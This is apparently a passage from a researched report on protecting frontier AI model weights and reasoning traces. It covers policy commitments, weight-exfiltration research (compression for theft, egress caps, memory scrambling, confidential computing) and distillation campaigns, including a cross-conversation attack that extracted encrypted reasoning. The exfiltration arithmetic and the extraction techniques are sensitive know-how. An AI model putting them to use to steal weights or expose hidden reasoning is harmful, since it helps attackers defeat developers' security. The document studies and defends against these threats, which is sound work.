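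The recommendations for models that could automate AI research also bear indirectly on the cloud dispute. Under them, developers should guard against malicious insiders with the highest level of access and restrict even the chief executive. But companies under a credible industry-wide safety regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". Google, which hosts Claude and competes with it, could therefore stop counting as a threat if it were under such a regime, even if nobody classified its staff as insiders.

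Anthropic has moved many of its specific security goals out of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and into its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which it can update more often. The roadmap reports that by April 2, 2026, the company had selected and started two "moonshot" research projects, which the policy describes as a search for unusual ways to protect against the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic publishes the goals but redacts parts of the roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the policy, Anthropic accepts that missing the goals would "reflect poorly" on it.

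The blogger thezvi is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, finding almost no meaningful commitments left about releasing models, since Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then judges that argument itself. This criticism is a little too broad for weight security, where the promise not to fall below the 2025 protections is still somewhat meaningful. But it is fair about cloud partners, because outsiders no longer have the text they could have used to challenge Anthropic's judgment.

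### Other developers and the law

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also tie security to what a model can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires adequate security controls before the company deploys any model it rates "High" in a dangerous capability. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 uses RAND's security levels and recommends roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction. That is less than Anthropic promised for a similar danger, because SL2 is not designed to stop crime syndicates. The dispute over cloud partners matters less for Google, which can serve its models from its own data centres. OpenAI's position is closer to Anthropic's, since Microsoft and Amazon both run its models.

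These policies are voluntary, but since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Developers can sign the EU's code of practice to help show that they comply. Those that sign must specify which attackers, including insiders, their security is meant to stop, which is the kind of list that Anthropic has removed from its own policy.

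California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized transfer by "internal or external parties". Because the wording covers both, it makes little difference whether a cloud technician counts as an insider. Developers must follow the framework they publish or face fines of up to $1 million per violation, but the law sets no minimum level of security. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, largely follows California's law.

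Anthropic uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53. The framework covers the protection of model weights, and breaking it can lead to a fine, while the Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. A critic who wanted to reopen the cloud dispute would therefore have more leverage with the compliance framework.

### Outside checks

These documents show what companies have promised, but only an outside check can show what is in place. The 2025 standard required plans for independent testing, including a sample-based audit of whether the controls worked. Anthropic stated in its launch report that third-party audits of its early ASL-3 design had led to important suggestions. It also listed several security certifications, including SOC 2 Type 2, for which an auditor examines whether a company's controls worked over a set period. Such certificates are useful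 evidence of an orderly security programme, but they do not show whether attackers could steal the weights from a partner's server.

The current policy provides for two kinds of outside review. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the results were good. Outside experts may also review the Risk Reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months, which describe its security measures and how well they work. This second review is compulsory only if the trust that helps oversee Anthropic requests it, or if the report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. Reviewers see an almost complete text, cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and publish their findings. However, they are chosen for their expertise in testing models for dangerous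 capabilities, which is a different skill from attacking hardware.

Anthropic has already disclosed gaps between its promises and its practice in its own reports. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers a report that corrected an earlier safety report. In it, Anthropic also disclosed that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. The access path stayed open for several weeks, until an outside tip in April 2026. Anthropic then contained the problem within 90 minutes, and nobody took any model weights. The contractors worked for other companies but had been given access to do a job for Anthropic, so their status was unclear in the same way as that of the cloud companies' staff.

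Anthropic has since tried to tighten security at some of its partners. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that, after other incidents in third-party environments, the company made requests of the organizations that test its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards. Those organizations are not cloud hosts. To settle the cloud dispute, an independent team would need physical access to a partner's server while it was running Claude, and permission to try to extract the weights. Anthropic's policy does not require such a test.

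## Experiments on taking weights out of serving systems

An inference server always needs an outgoing connection to answer customers, and an intruder who takes over the server can try to send the weights out over that connection. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) reports that checks on the server's answers can limit this kind of theft but never fully prevent it.

The developer's main advantage is that the weights are far larger than ordinary answers. Calder Bank's 500-word loan summary takes up about 3 kilobytes, so weights of 2 terabytes would be as large as about 670 million such summaries. Ryan Greenblatt made this point in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 post from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Most things that defenders protect, such as source code or a dissident's emails, are far smaller than the weights. Anthropic's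 egress limits rely on the same difference in size.

This advantage shrinks if the thief can make the file smaller first.

### Compressing weights for theft

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested how far an attacker could compress a model and still have a useful one. They assumed that the attacker had already broken into an inference server and could read the unencrypted weights, and they did not study how the break-in happened. They also assumed that the attacker could not physically remove a drive and had to send the data out over the network, slowly enough to pass for normal traffic. This kind of theft differs from distillation, and from the 2024 work in which researchers recovered the exact final layer of a production model through its API.

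The number of days needed to steal the weights, T, is their compressed size divided by the amount of data the attacker can send each day without attracting attention. This gives T = M × c / (E × N × s), where M is the model's size, c is the fraction left after compression, E is the data sent to each user per day, N is the number of accounts the attacker controls, and s is the share of that data that can carry stolen material. If the defender has a fixed chance p of noticing the theft each day, the attacker finishes undetected with probability (1 − p)^T.

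Developers compress models to make them cheaper to run, but the compressed version has to work immediately and answer quickly. A thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later. Brown and colleagues replaced small groups of weights with the closest match from a short shared list, then trained the restored model further. They judged the result mainly by MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test covering many subjects.

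| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction from 16 bits | MMLU score | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B (original score 56.5) | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 | 1.0 |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 | 1.6 |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 | 8.1 |
| Qwen2-7B (original score 70.5) | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 | 5.0 |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 | 9.3 |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5 | 22.0 |

The main result is for Qwen2-1.5B, an open model from Alibaba with about 1.5 billion weights. Brown and colleagues report 16-fold compression with a 1.6% loss on MMLU, but 1.15 bits per weight is closer to 14-fold, and the loss is 1.6 percentage points. The repair training used one billion tokens, about 0.01% of the model's original training data. Random weights given the same training scored 25.6, roughly what guessing would achieve, so the knowledge came from the compressed weights and not from the repair.

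MMLU may understate the damage. On a separate measure of the model's error in predicting ordinary web text, the original scored 3.28, the 8-fold version 3.33, and the 14-fold version 3.69.

Qwen2-7B, the larger model, did much worse, losing 22 points at 11-fold compression, nearly half of its margin over random guessing. It got only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth of what the smaller model got, so the experiment can't separate the effect of model size from the effect of less repair training. At the two milder compression settings, the new method scored about the same as an existing method designed for everyday use.

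Brown and colleagues nevertheless suspect that larger models are easier to compress. They extrapolate that Meta's Llama-3-70B might shrink 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per weight, based on how closely the restored weights matched the originals. They did not run full tests of what the compressed model could do, and the Qwen2-7B result is a good reason to wait for those tests before relying on the figure.

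The paper's main claim is that compression could cut the time needed to steal a model's weights from months to days. Its example is a model with 1.8 trillion weights, roughly calibrated to GPT-4, and an attacker who controls up to 200,000 accounts and uses up to a tenth of their traffic. At those upper limits, with text answers only, the formula gives 6,000 days without compression and about 190 days with 32-fold compression. If each user also receives one image a day, the theft takes about 118 days without compression and just under four with it. The claim therefore depends on images as well as compression, and the 32-fold compression is stronger than any the team tried on either Qwen2 model.

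### A worked example

Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and an intruder can send out 1 gigabyte a day without being noticed. Both numbers are invented. Stealing the weights would take 2,000 days without compression, 125 days with 16-fold compression, and 20 days with 100-fold compression.

| Daily chance of detection | Chance of finishing, no compression | After 16-fold compression | After 100-fold compression |
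|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14% | 88% | 98% |
| 1% | Near zero | 28% | 82% |
| 5% | Near zero | 0.2% | 36% |

Better monitoring can offset much of what attackers gain from compression. If the security team raises its daily chance of detection from 1% to 5%, a theft using 16-fold compression almost always fails. But monitoring has to be very good to stop a theft that takes only 20 days. Brown and colleagues used a daily chance of 0.1% in their own estimates because they expected attackers to adjust their activity to keep the risk low.

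A fixed daily chance of detection is a simplification, because sending more data each day should make the theft easier to notice. If the daily risk is instead proportional to the amount sent, an intruder who doubles the rate to 2 gigabytes a day finishes in half the time but runs twice the daily risk, so the chance of success after 16-fold compression stays at about 28%. Under this assumption, the chance of success depends on the size of the file and not on the speed of the transfer. If the risk grows faster than the rate, perhaps because an alarm goes off above some threshold, the attacker does better by sending the data more slowly.

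The saving from compression also depends on the file's starting size. Developers commonly serve models at a half or a quarter of their 16-bit size, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge, and applying the 16-fold figure to an already compressed file would count the same saving twice. If the 2 terabytes already store each weight in 4 bits, reducing them to 1.15 bits shrinks the file only about 3.5-fold. The theft then takes 575 days, and at a 1% daily chance of detection the intruder has about a 0.3% chance of finishing undetected.

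### From small models to a frontier service

The arithmetic applies to a model of any size, but the compression results may not. A frontier model has hundreds of times as many weights as Qwen2-7B, and nobody outside the developers can check how far those weights could be compressed before performance suffered. A multiple-choice test is also a poor measure of the abilities that make such a model worth stealing, such as working through long programming or research tasks, where small errors can build up.

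Repairing a frontier model would also be expensive. Training on one billion tokens is cheap for a model with 1.5 billion weights, but even briefly training a model with more than a trillion weights requires a large cluster of processors. That is a smaller obstacle for a state or a rival AI company than for a criminal group, so extreme compression probably helps strong attackers more than weak ones.

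The assumed breach has a bigger effect on the overall risk. All the probabilities in the table apply only once an intruder controls the server and can read the weights. If the chance of that happening in a given year were 5%, a 28% chance of completing the theft would mean a 1.4% chance of theft that year. The experiments do not help estimate the chance of a breach.

Brown and colleagues also left out the computing work that the thief would have to do on the captured server, which could raise an alarm. However, they may have understated the risk by assuming that a partial copy is worth far less than a complete one. That seems reasonable if the thief wants a working model, but a rival might learn something about the model's design from a fragment.

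### Limiting outgoing data

An egress limit can work even if an intruder controls all the software on the server, provided that separate equipment enforces the limit. In his 2024 post, Greenblatt estimated a 25% chance that such limits could fairly cheaply prevent any theft that did not involve physically entering the data centre, and a 60% chance that they would be a useful line of defence if developers put real effort into them. He was not a security expert, and he noted that the answer depended on traffic figures that only the AI companies had.

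A cap on outgoing data can't be lower than what customers need. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Roy Rinberg estimates very roughly that OpenAI produces 1 terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model's weights are about the same size. If the cap just fit this traffic, an intruder who took over the whole connection could copy the model in a day. One reader thought 1 to 10 terabytes was reasonable for both the weights and the daily text from a single data centre.

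Another reader objected, fairly, that somebody would surely notice if every request failed for 24 hours. But the cap needs some room for busy periods, and an intruder could use that room. If the developer sets the cap at 1.5 terabytes a day and customers use 1 terabyte on an average day, an intruder could copy Rinberg's 1-terabyte model in two days using the spare half-terabyte. No customer requests would fail, so the developer would have to notice the extra traffic.

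A developer can lower the cap by compressing the answers. In Greenblatt's design, an inner data centre holds the strong model, and an outer one holds a weaker model whose theft the developer could tolerate. Both sites can compute what the weaker model would probably write next, so the inner site needs to send only enough information to correct those predictions. The outer site rebuilds the answer and passes it to the customer. Prompts don't count towards the cap because they travel inwards, and any reasoning that the customer doesn't need to see can stay inside.

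*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's answers can be compressed. On real chatbot conversations, an ordinary language model compressed the text to 18% of its size, and small add-ons trained for particular topics compressed it to about 9%. Asking the model to rewrite its answers as briefly as possible reduced answers to mathematics and coding problems to about 3%. Dividing Rinberg's one day by these figures lengthens it to about 6, 11 and 33 days. The first two methods reproduce the answer exactly, while the third changes the wording, which a bank might accept in a chat window but not in a contract.

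The same team tried a more extreme method based on the game Twenty Questions. A small model attempts a problem, the strong model answers ten yes-or-no questions about the attempt, and the small model tries again. Only ten bits have to leave the protected site. On easier tests, the small model solved 23% to 72% of the problems that it had first failed but a stronger model had solved. On harder tests, it solved 7% to 38% of such problems.

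Much of this gain came from having the small model work through the problems a second time. On one set of school mathematics problems, it recovered 23.3% with the strong model's help and 19.1% when it answered its own questions. On a set of competition problems, it did slightly better without the strong model. Rinberg calculated that the method could extend the one day to 250 if it worked every time, but he does not consider it ready for production. Until it is more reliable, customers paying for the strong model would often get the small model's mistakes.

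Voice and video make it much harder to keep a tight cap on outgoing data. Based on the usage figures in the compression study, a customer who reads text, views an image and listens to half an hour of generated speech a day receives about 1,000 times as much data as one who only reads text. Half an hour of video raises the figure to nearly 40,000 times. Brown and colleagues suggest separating the machines that hold the language model from those that produce the media. The language model's servers would then only need to send out text, so the developer could keep a low cap on their outgoing data.

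These measures do little to protect small secrets. A company may adapt a model to its own work with an add-on file of about 100 megabytes. Rinberg estimates that a team using such a model on its own premises might send out 1 gigabyte a day. At that rate, an intruder could copy the add-on in 2.4 hours. Passwords and customer records are often even smaller than the add-on.

Anthropic did not announce the rate of its traffic caps when it introduced them in 2025, but it said that, as a side benefit, setting them forced its staff to learn how data was leaving its internal systems. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues goes further by requiring a physical cap on each "weight enclave", an isolated group of machines with direct access to the weights. Each enclave must stay within one building, and anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted drives. The draft warns that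 this could make it impossible to train a model across several sites. The draft also applies to a network without outside connections, so it doesn't solve the problem of serving customers.

A developer can also have a separate machine recompute the model's answers and flag any that the model would have been unlikely to produce. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) estimated from tests on open models that this could slow a theft more than 200-fold. The 2026 follow-up, however, found that some very slow leaks still went undetected for 250 responses.

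### Changing and marking the weights

Brown and colleagues tried three defences that alter the weights. One was to train the model to be harder to compress. This made compression only 3% to 10% harder, which would add 4 to 13 days to the 125-day theft in the earlier example.

Another defence was to rearrange the weights regularly in ways that don't affect the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. Brown and colleagues found that an attacker could undo this with little effort for a single layer. Recovering the whole model at once was much harder, so the defence may still slow a thief down somewhat, but they do not think it is enough by itself.

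The most promising of the three was a forensic watermark, a hidden mark that shows where a stolen copy came from. The developer makes tiny changes to selected weights to encode 128 bits of information, such as the time and the data centre. Adding the mark to one layer took a tenth of a second on a single graphics processor. After the team trained the model on another 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the mark's raw bits were wrong, and error correction recovered the full message.

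If a developer keeps copies of a model in many regions, a different mark in each copy's weights could identify the site that leaked. But the mark can't stop the theft, and the developer has to obtain the stolen weights to read it. It couldn't do that if a government ran the stolen model in secret.

The watermark test was also much milder than the theft in the same paper. Brown and colleagues did not try to remove the mark deliberately, and they did not report whether it survives their own compression. Repairing the compressed Qwen2-1.5B took about 800 times as much training as the watermark test used. Watermarking is an easy precaution, and the mark may survive all of this, but its chance of working is currently unknown.

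### Flaws in shared systems

An intruder may be able to get a model's weights without breaking into the inference server. Cloud customers often share networks and equipment, and a flaw in the separation between them can expose one customer's data to another. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes several ways this could expose a model's weights.

In one earlier demonstration, called TunnelS, researchers used a machine outside the service to copy the contents of a graphics processor's memory. They ran no code on the victim's server, which kept working normally. In another, called Hermes, researchers recorded the traffic between a server and its graphics processor and reconstructed a model exactly. These research attacks on test systems show that the equipment around a server can expose a model even when the server's own software is sound.

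Attackers can get into a serving system through ordinary software flaws. Jain and colleagues cite the 2024 XZ Utils backdoor, malicious code in a widely used compression package that could give an outsider remote access to a machine. Linux distributors withdrew the affected versions, and replacing the package fixed the flaw.

Other problems require the cloud company to change how it runs its machines. LeftoverLocals, the 2024 flaw that exposed data left in a graphics processor's memory, is one of a group of weaknesses that arise when a system doesn't fully clear its memory between users. Poorly separated networks can let one customer reach another's private memory, and the remedy is stricter separation. Reserving whole machines for one developer, as RAND wanted at SL3, keeps other customers off the same server but not off the same network.

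### Scrambling the graphics processor's memory

CloakLM defends against attackers who can read a graphics processor's memory or its connection to the rest of the server. Serving software normally loads a model in order and places its weights in large continuous blocks. An attacker with a raw copy of the memory can use this order to work out where each part of the model belongs.

Jain and colleagues changed the serving software to load the layers in random order, scatter the weights across physical memory, and fill spare capacity on the connection with meaningless traffic. The software keeps a map of the real arrangement, so the model still gives the same answers.

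Researchers tested CloakLM on Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 30 billion weights. It reduced the share of memory in continuous stretches from more than 90% to less than 3%. With the ordinary arrangement, the researchers could reconstruct up to 11 gigabytes of a model from a memory copy in about eight hours, but with CloakLM they could not reconstruct even 64 megabytes in the same time. CloakLM's extra traffic also slowed the copying of 48 gigabytes from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

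The overhead was small. Loading the largest model took about 35 seconds longer, and rearranging the memory took 1.5 to 3 seconds. The team measured no slowdown in normal use when the software rearranged the memory only occasionally, but rearranging it very often reduced performance.

These results are encouraging, but they depend heavily on how the test attacker worked. It tried different arrangements of the memory, looking for one that produced a known correct answer. Another attacker might find clues in the weights and need far fewer attempts. Jain and colleagues say they succeed if rebuilding the model costs more than training a new one, but the attacker's failure after eight hours does not establish that it would.

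The researchers' test of the connection was even weaker. They lacked the hardware to intercept the traffic, so they simulated it from software records, and they attacked a small classifier that sorts its inputs into two groups. CloakLM reduced the accuracy of the stolen copy from about 90% to about 50%, no better than random guessing. Nobody has shown the same result with a large language model and a real listening device.

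CloakLM also requires a trustworthy server, because an intruder who controls the operating system can read the map and undo the scrambling. It therefore offers no protection against the attacker in the compression study. It suits a developer that rents machines but runs its own software on them. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS runs the software, so AWS would have to install the defence and would hold the map.

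### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is designed to protect the weights from the people who operate the machine. The processor creates an area of memory that other software can't read, encrypts data sent to and from the graphics processor, and produces a signed record of the software that is running. A developer can withhold the key to its weights until it has checked this record. Cloud companies also sell the technology as a way to keep customers' prompts private.

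Jain and colleagues estimate from earlier measurements that it slows responses by roughly 10% to 20%. They think this slowdown is why most services still run without it. A 10% delay may hardly matter to a loan officer waiting for a summary, but it matters more to a provider whose agents make hundreds of calls per task.

On current NVIDIA hardware, the weights sit unencrypted in the graphics processor's main memory. Access controls stop other software from reading them, but someone with physical access to the memory may be able to bypass those controls. According to Jain and colleagues, NVIDIA leaves the memory unencrypted because the processor reads the weights constantly, and encrypting them would slow it down too much.

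The protected area also has to include every machine that handles the weights. NVIDIA's largest protected area covers one rack of linked processors. A model spread over several racks sends data across ordinary network connections, which this technology doesn't encrypt. A single older machine in the group also breaks the guarantee for all of them.

Thiergart and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their draft standard, noting that manufacturers of commercial confidential computing products exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to stop. That exclusion is important to the argument over Anthropic's cloud partners, where the feared attacker was a team with physical access to the machine. Confidential computing would make that team's job harder, but the manufacturers do not promise to stop such an attack.

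For SL5, the draft calls for graphics processors that can block access from the rest of the server without relying on the server's software, encrypt the links between processors, and resist tampering wherever the weights are unencrypted. It also calls for protection against combinations of approved programs that are harmless separately but could leak data together. With Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, developers already don't have to trust the server's main processor. But new hardware features take years to develop, and the draft aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. It advises AI companies to press chip makers for these features while the next processors are still being designed.

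## Traffic evidence of models copied through ordinary accounts

To copy a model by distillation, a competitor needs accounts, a long list of questions, and a model of its own to train on the answers. Encryption and egress limits around the weights don't prevent this, because the provider sells the answers.

### From answers to a new model

The copier sends many prompts to the stronger model, called the "teacher", saves the answers, and trains its own model, the "student", to write the same answers itself. For a prompt x and an answer made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, training reduces

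L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the student gives to each token of the teacher's answer, after reading the prompt and the tokens before it. L is low when the student would have written much the same thing.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. They object when a rival distils their models in breach of the terms of use. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says the student model's ability depends partly on how many answers the copier can get and how much computing power it has for training. A copier therefore still needs a lot of chips, and it ends up with a different model from the one it copied.

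Some of the traffic that Anthropic traced to the Chinese developer DeepSeek consisted of requests for Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria. Such grades can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a student model tries a task many times and learns from the attempts that score well. Copiers also use the teacher model to write thousands of practice tasks.

The most valuable material is the model's chain of thought, or reasoning trace, which is the set of intermediate steps a frontier model usually writes out before it replies. Suppose Calder Bank's assistant has to decide whether a borrower can afford a loan. The final answer may be one word, but the trace shows which figures the model took from the file, how it combined them, and where it caught a mistake. A student model trained on the trace can learn each step directly instead of having to infer the method from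 the answer.

ITHome's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* describes an internal OpenAI study that compared two groups of student models on cybersecurity tasks. One group learned from a teacher model's exact traces, while the other got only its final answers, summaries of its reasoning and records of its tool use. The students with exact traces generally did better. They kept their advantage after further reinforcement learning when they had a larger computing budget for each answer, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. Answers and summaries are still useful to a copier, though less so than exact traces.

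Providers therefore withhold the exact trace. OpenAI gives the customer's software an encrypted block, which the software returns with its next request so that OpenAI doesn't have to store the trace. Anthropic returns a "thinking signature", a reference that its API uses to look up the trace later. Both can lead back to the hidden reasoning, and copiers found ways to exploit this.

### Why each sales channel adds a route

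Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Chinese developers that want Claude's answers usually go through relays, which pool accounts and hide the real user. Anthropic found that these relay networks spread their requests across its own API and the cloud platforms, so banning one account or closing one route did not stop them. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

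A different company sees the traffic on each channel. Anthropic can't see the prompts on Amazon Bedrock, for example, so a campaign that ran partly there and partly on Anthropic's own API could look small to both Anthropic and AWS. Aggregators, which offer many developers' models through one interface, may remove the information about who sent a request. Subscriptions are another route, since a team can share accounts priced for individuals.

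Protections can also differ between channels. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI's next step in September 2026 was to give partner-hosted models the same protection as its own tools. This suggests that some partner-hosted models did not have it yet.

### What Anthropic recorded

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude through more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot concentrated on coding and tool use. In many of its prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out, which produces a kind of chain of thought even if Claude's original reasoning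 stays hidden.

Anthropic based its attributions on network addresses, information attached to the requests, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, matching observations by other companies. Shared payment methods and coordinated timing connected DeepSeek's accounts to each other, and Anthropic traced them to specific researchers. It matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It compared MiniMax's traffic with the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

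The links to named staff are the most persuasive of these grounds. Repetitive prompts and synchronized accounts can show that somebody is collecting training data, but they are weak evidence of which company is paying, because a relay serves many customers. Anthropic has described its evidence about staff but has not published the records, so outsiders can judge only whether the method is sound.

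Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covered seven Chinese developers and reported much larger numbers. It gave totals for five of the developers, over periods of different lengths.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
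| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The daily averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume that Anthropic counted all 92 days. If it did, DeepSeek sent more than three times as much traffic per day as Moonshot, although its total was smaller. The short periods may also have been unusually busy, so projecting their daily averages over a whole year would be wrong.

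An exchange with Claude does not necessarily become training data. Most of the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Zhipu over ten days in June served to clean reasoning that Zhipu had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to develop its training systems and study model designs. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed those customers Claude's answers. Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The totals therefore measure how heavily these companies relied on Claude and give an upper limit on how much training data the recorded traffic produced.

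This forwarding also exposed customers' data. An engineer who believed he was using Kimi sent internal code and working credentials from several large Chinese companies to Anthropic. DeepSeek forwarded requests containing credentials for a Russian government database. Xiaomi answered its customers without Claude but later replayed their saved conversations to it, including some from routing services popular in the United States and Europe. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi extended a free trial of one of its own models to collect more of these conversations.

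Limiting requests per account is a weak defence because a campaign can spread its requests over thousands of accounts. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. A provider could notice that, although a busy corporate customer may send more. In one ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day. Many office workers ask a chatbot more questions than that. The provider has to link the accounts to find such a campaign.

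### What OpenAI recorded

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, 2026, describes a smaller operation aimed at hidden reasoning. The operation began at a low level in the first week of July. On July 24 and 25, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that fitted an extraction pattern, or about four per user. OpenAI then found related prompts across a group of more than 15,000 users and stopped the activity by July 28, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*.

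The operators moved encrypted reasoning from one conversation to another, where they got a model to write it out in plain text. They did not break OpenAI's encryption or enter its databases. The attack worked because OpenAI's system failed to restrict each encrypted block to its original conversation, so it could still read the block in a different one. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had described the same kind of attack, which used its thinking signatures instead of encrypted blocks, and attributed it to Moonshot and DeepSeek.

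In early July, independent researchers confirmed the weakness by getting a weaker model from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to write out a stronger one's encrypted reasoning. Tom's Hardware reports that the attacks stopped working after the companies acknowledged the findings. Their test is the best outside support for this part of the account, but it can't show who else used the flaw or how much they took.

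OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but left open whether all the operators belonged to the same group. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to provide any, citing security. OpenAI also noted that the attempts did not necessarily succeed, and it did not publish a success rate or the number of users it connected to Moonshot. Its report is good evidence of a flaw and of an organized attempt to exploit it. Anthropic's reports make a stronger case against Moonshot because they explain more of the reasoning behind the attribution.

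### The joint advisory and its dates

On September 8, 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made the same accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They write that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the agencies' document the government's most detailed public account so far. A White House memorandum in April had already accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns, according to a report by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank.

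The agencies describe requests sent through the developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, aggregators, relays and shared premium subscriptions. Software switches to another route when a provider blocks one. The copiers also check whether the provider has started to send them worse answers.

The advisory makes three recommendations:

- AI companies should look for abnormal prompts, accounts and networks, including subscriptions with unusually heavy use and new accounts that go straight to their maximum.
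- They should subtly change their answers to suspected copiers, so that the answers are worth less as training data.
- Model developers, cloud platforms and aggregators should compare what they see, because a campaign may be visible only when they combine their records.

The agencies' list of six companies only partly matches Anthropic's. It includes StepFun, which Anthropic did not name, and omits Xiaomi and SenseTime, two companies on Anthropic's list. This suggests that the agencies did more than repeat Anthropic's findings, though they may have relied on other American companies with similar interests.

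The section on DeepSeek lists 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September. DeepSeek could not have distilled these three models through ordinary customer accounts by mid-2025.

Later versions of V3 could explain part of this. The advisory doesn't specify a version, and DeepSeek released several updated models under the V3 name in the second half of 2025, some of which it could have trained on answers from GPT-5. But the campaign would then have continued beyond mid-2025, so the end date would still be wrong, or at least very imprecise.

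It doesn't help with the original R1 either. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before most of the 12 models existed. Even Claude 3.7, the oldest Claude model on the list, came out a month later. A later update to R1 could have used some of them, but the original version, which caused alarm in Washington, could have learned only from the older OpenAI models. As separate evidence for that, Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) reports that Microsoft researchers saw people who allegedly belonged to DeepSeek take large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024.

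The list of models that Moonshot supposedly used is also odd because it includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that Moonshot could have used without fraudulent accounts. These errors don't undermine the general accusation, which Anthropic's records support in more detail, but they are a good reason not to use the advisory as proof that a particular American model helped to train a particular Chinese one.

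### Countermeasures and their measured effect

Anthropic and OpenAI have both focused on protecting their models' reasoning traces. Anthropic now has Claude summarize its reasoning, which makes a stolen transcript less useful. From Claude Fable 5.1 onwards, new API accounts can't change the instructions, tools or messages that come before Claude's reasoning, because copiers often edited them to make Claude reveal it. A two-stage classifier blocks extraction attempts. Anthropic also limits persistent abusers' usage, bans their accounts, and charges them for blocked requests, as The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports.

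In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cited early evidence that these methods had cut the data harvested by copiers by around 90% to 99%. The figure refers to reasoning tokens, of which copiers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Copiers that can no longer get reasoning traces can still collect ordinary answers, such as code, finished documents and grades.

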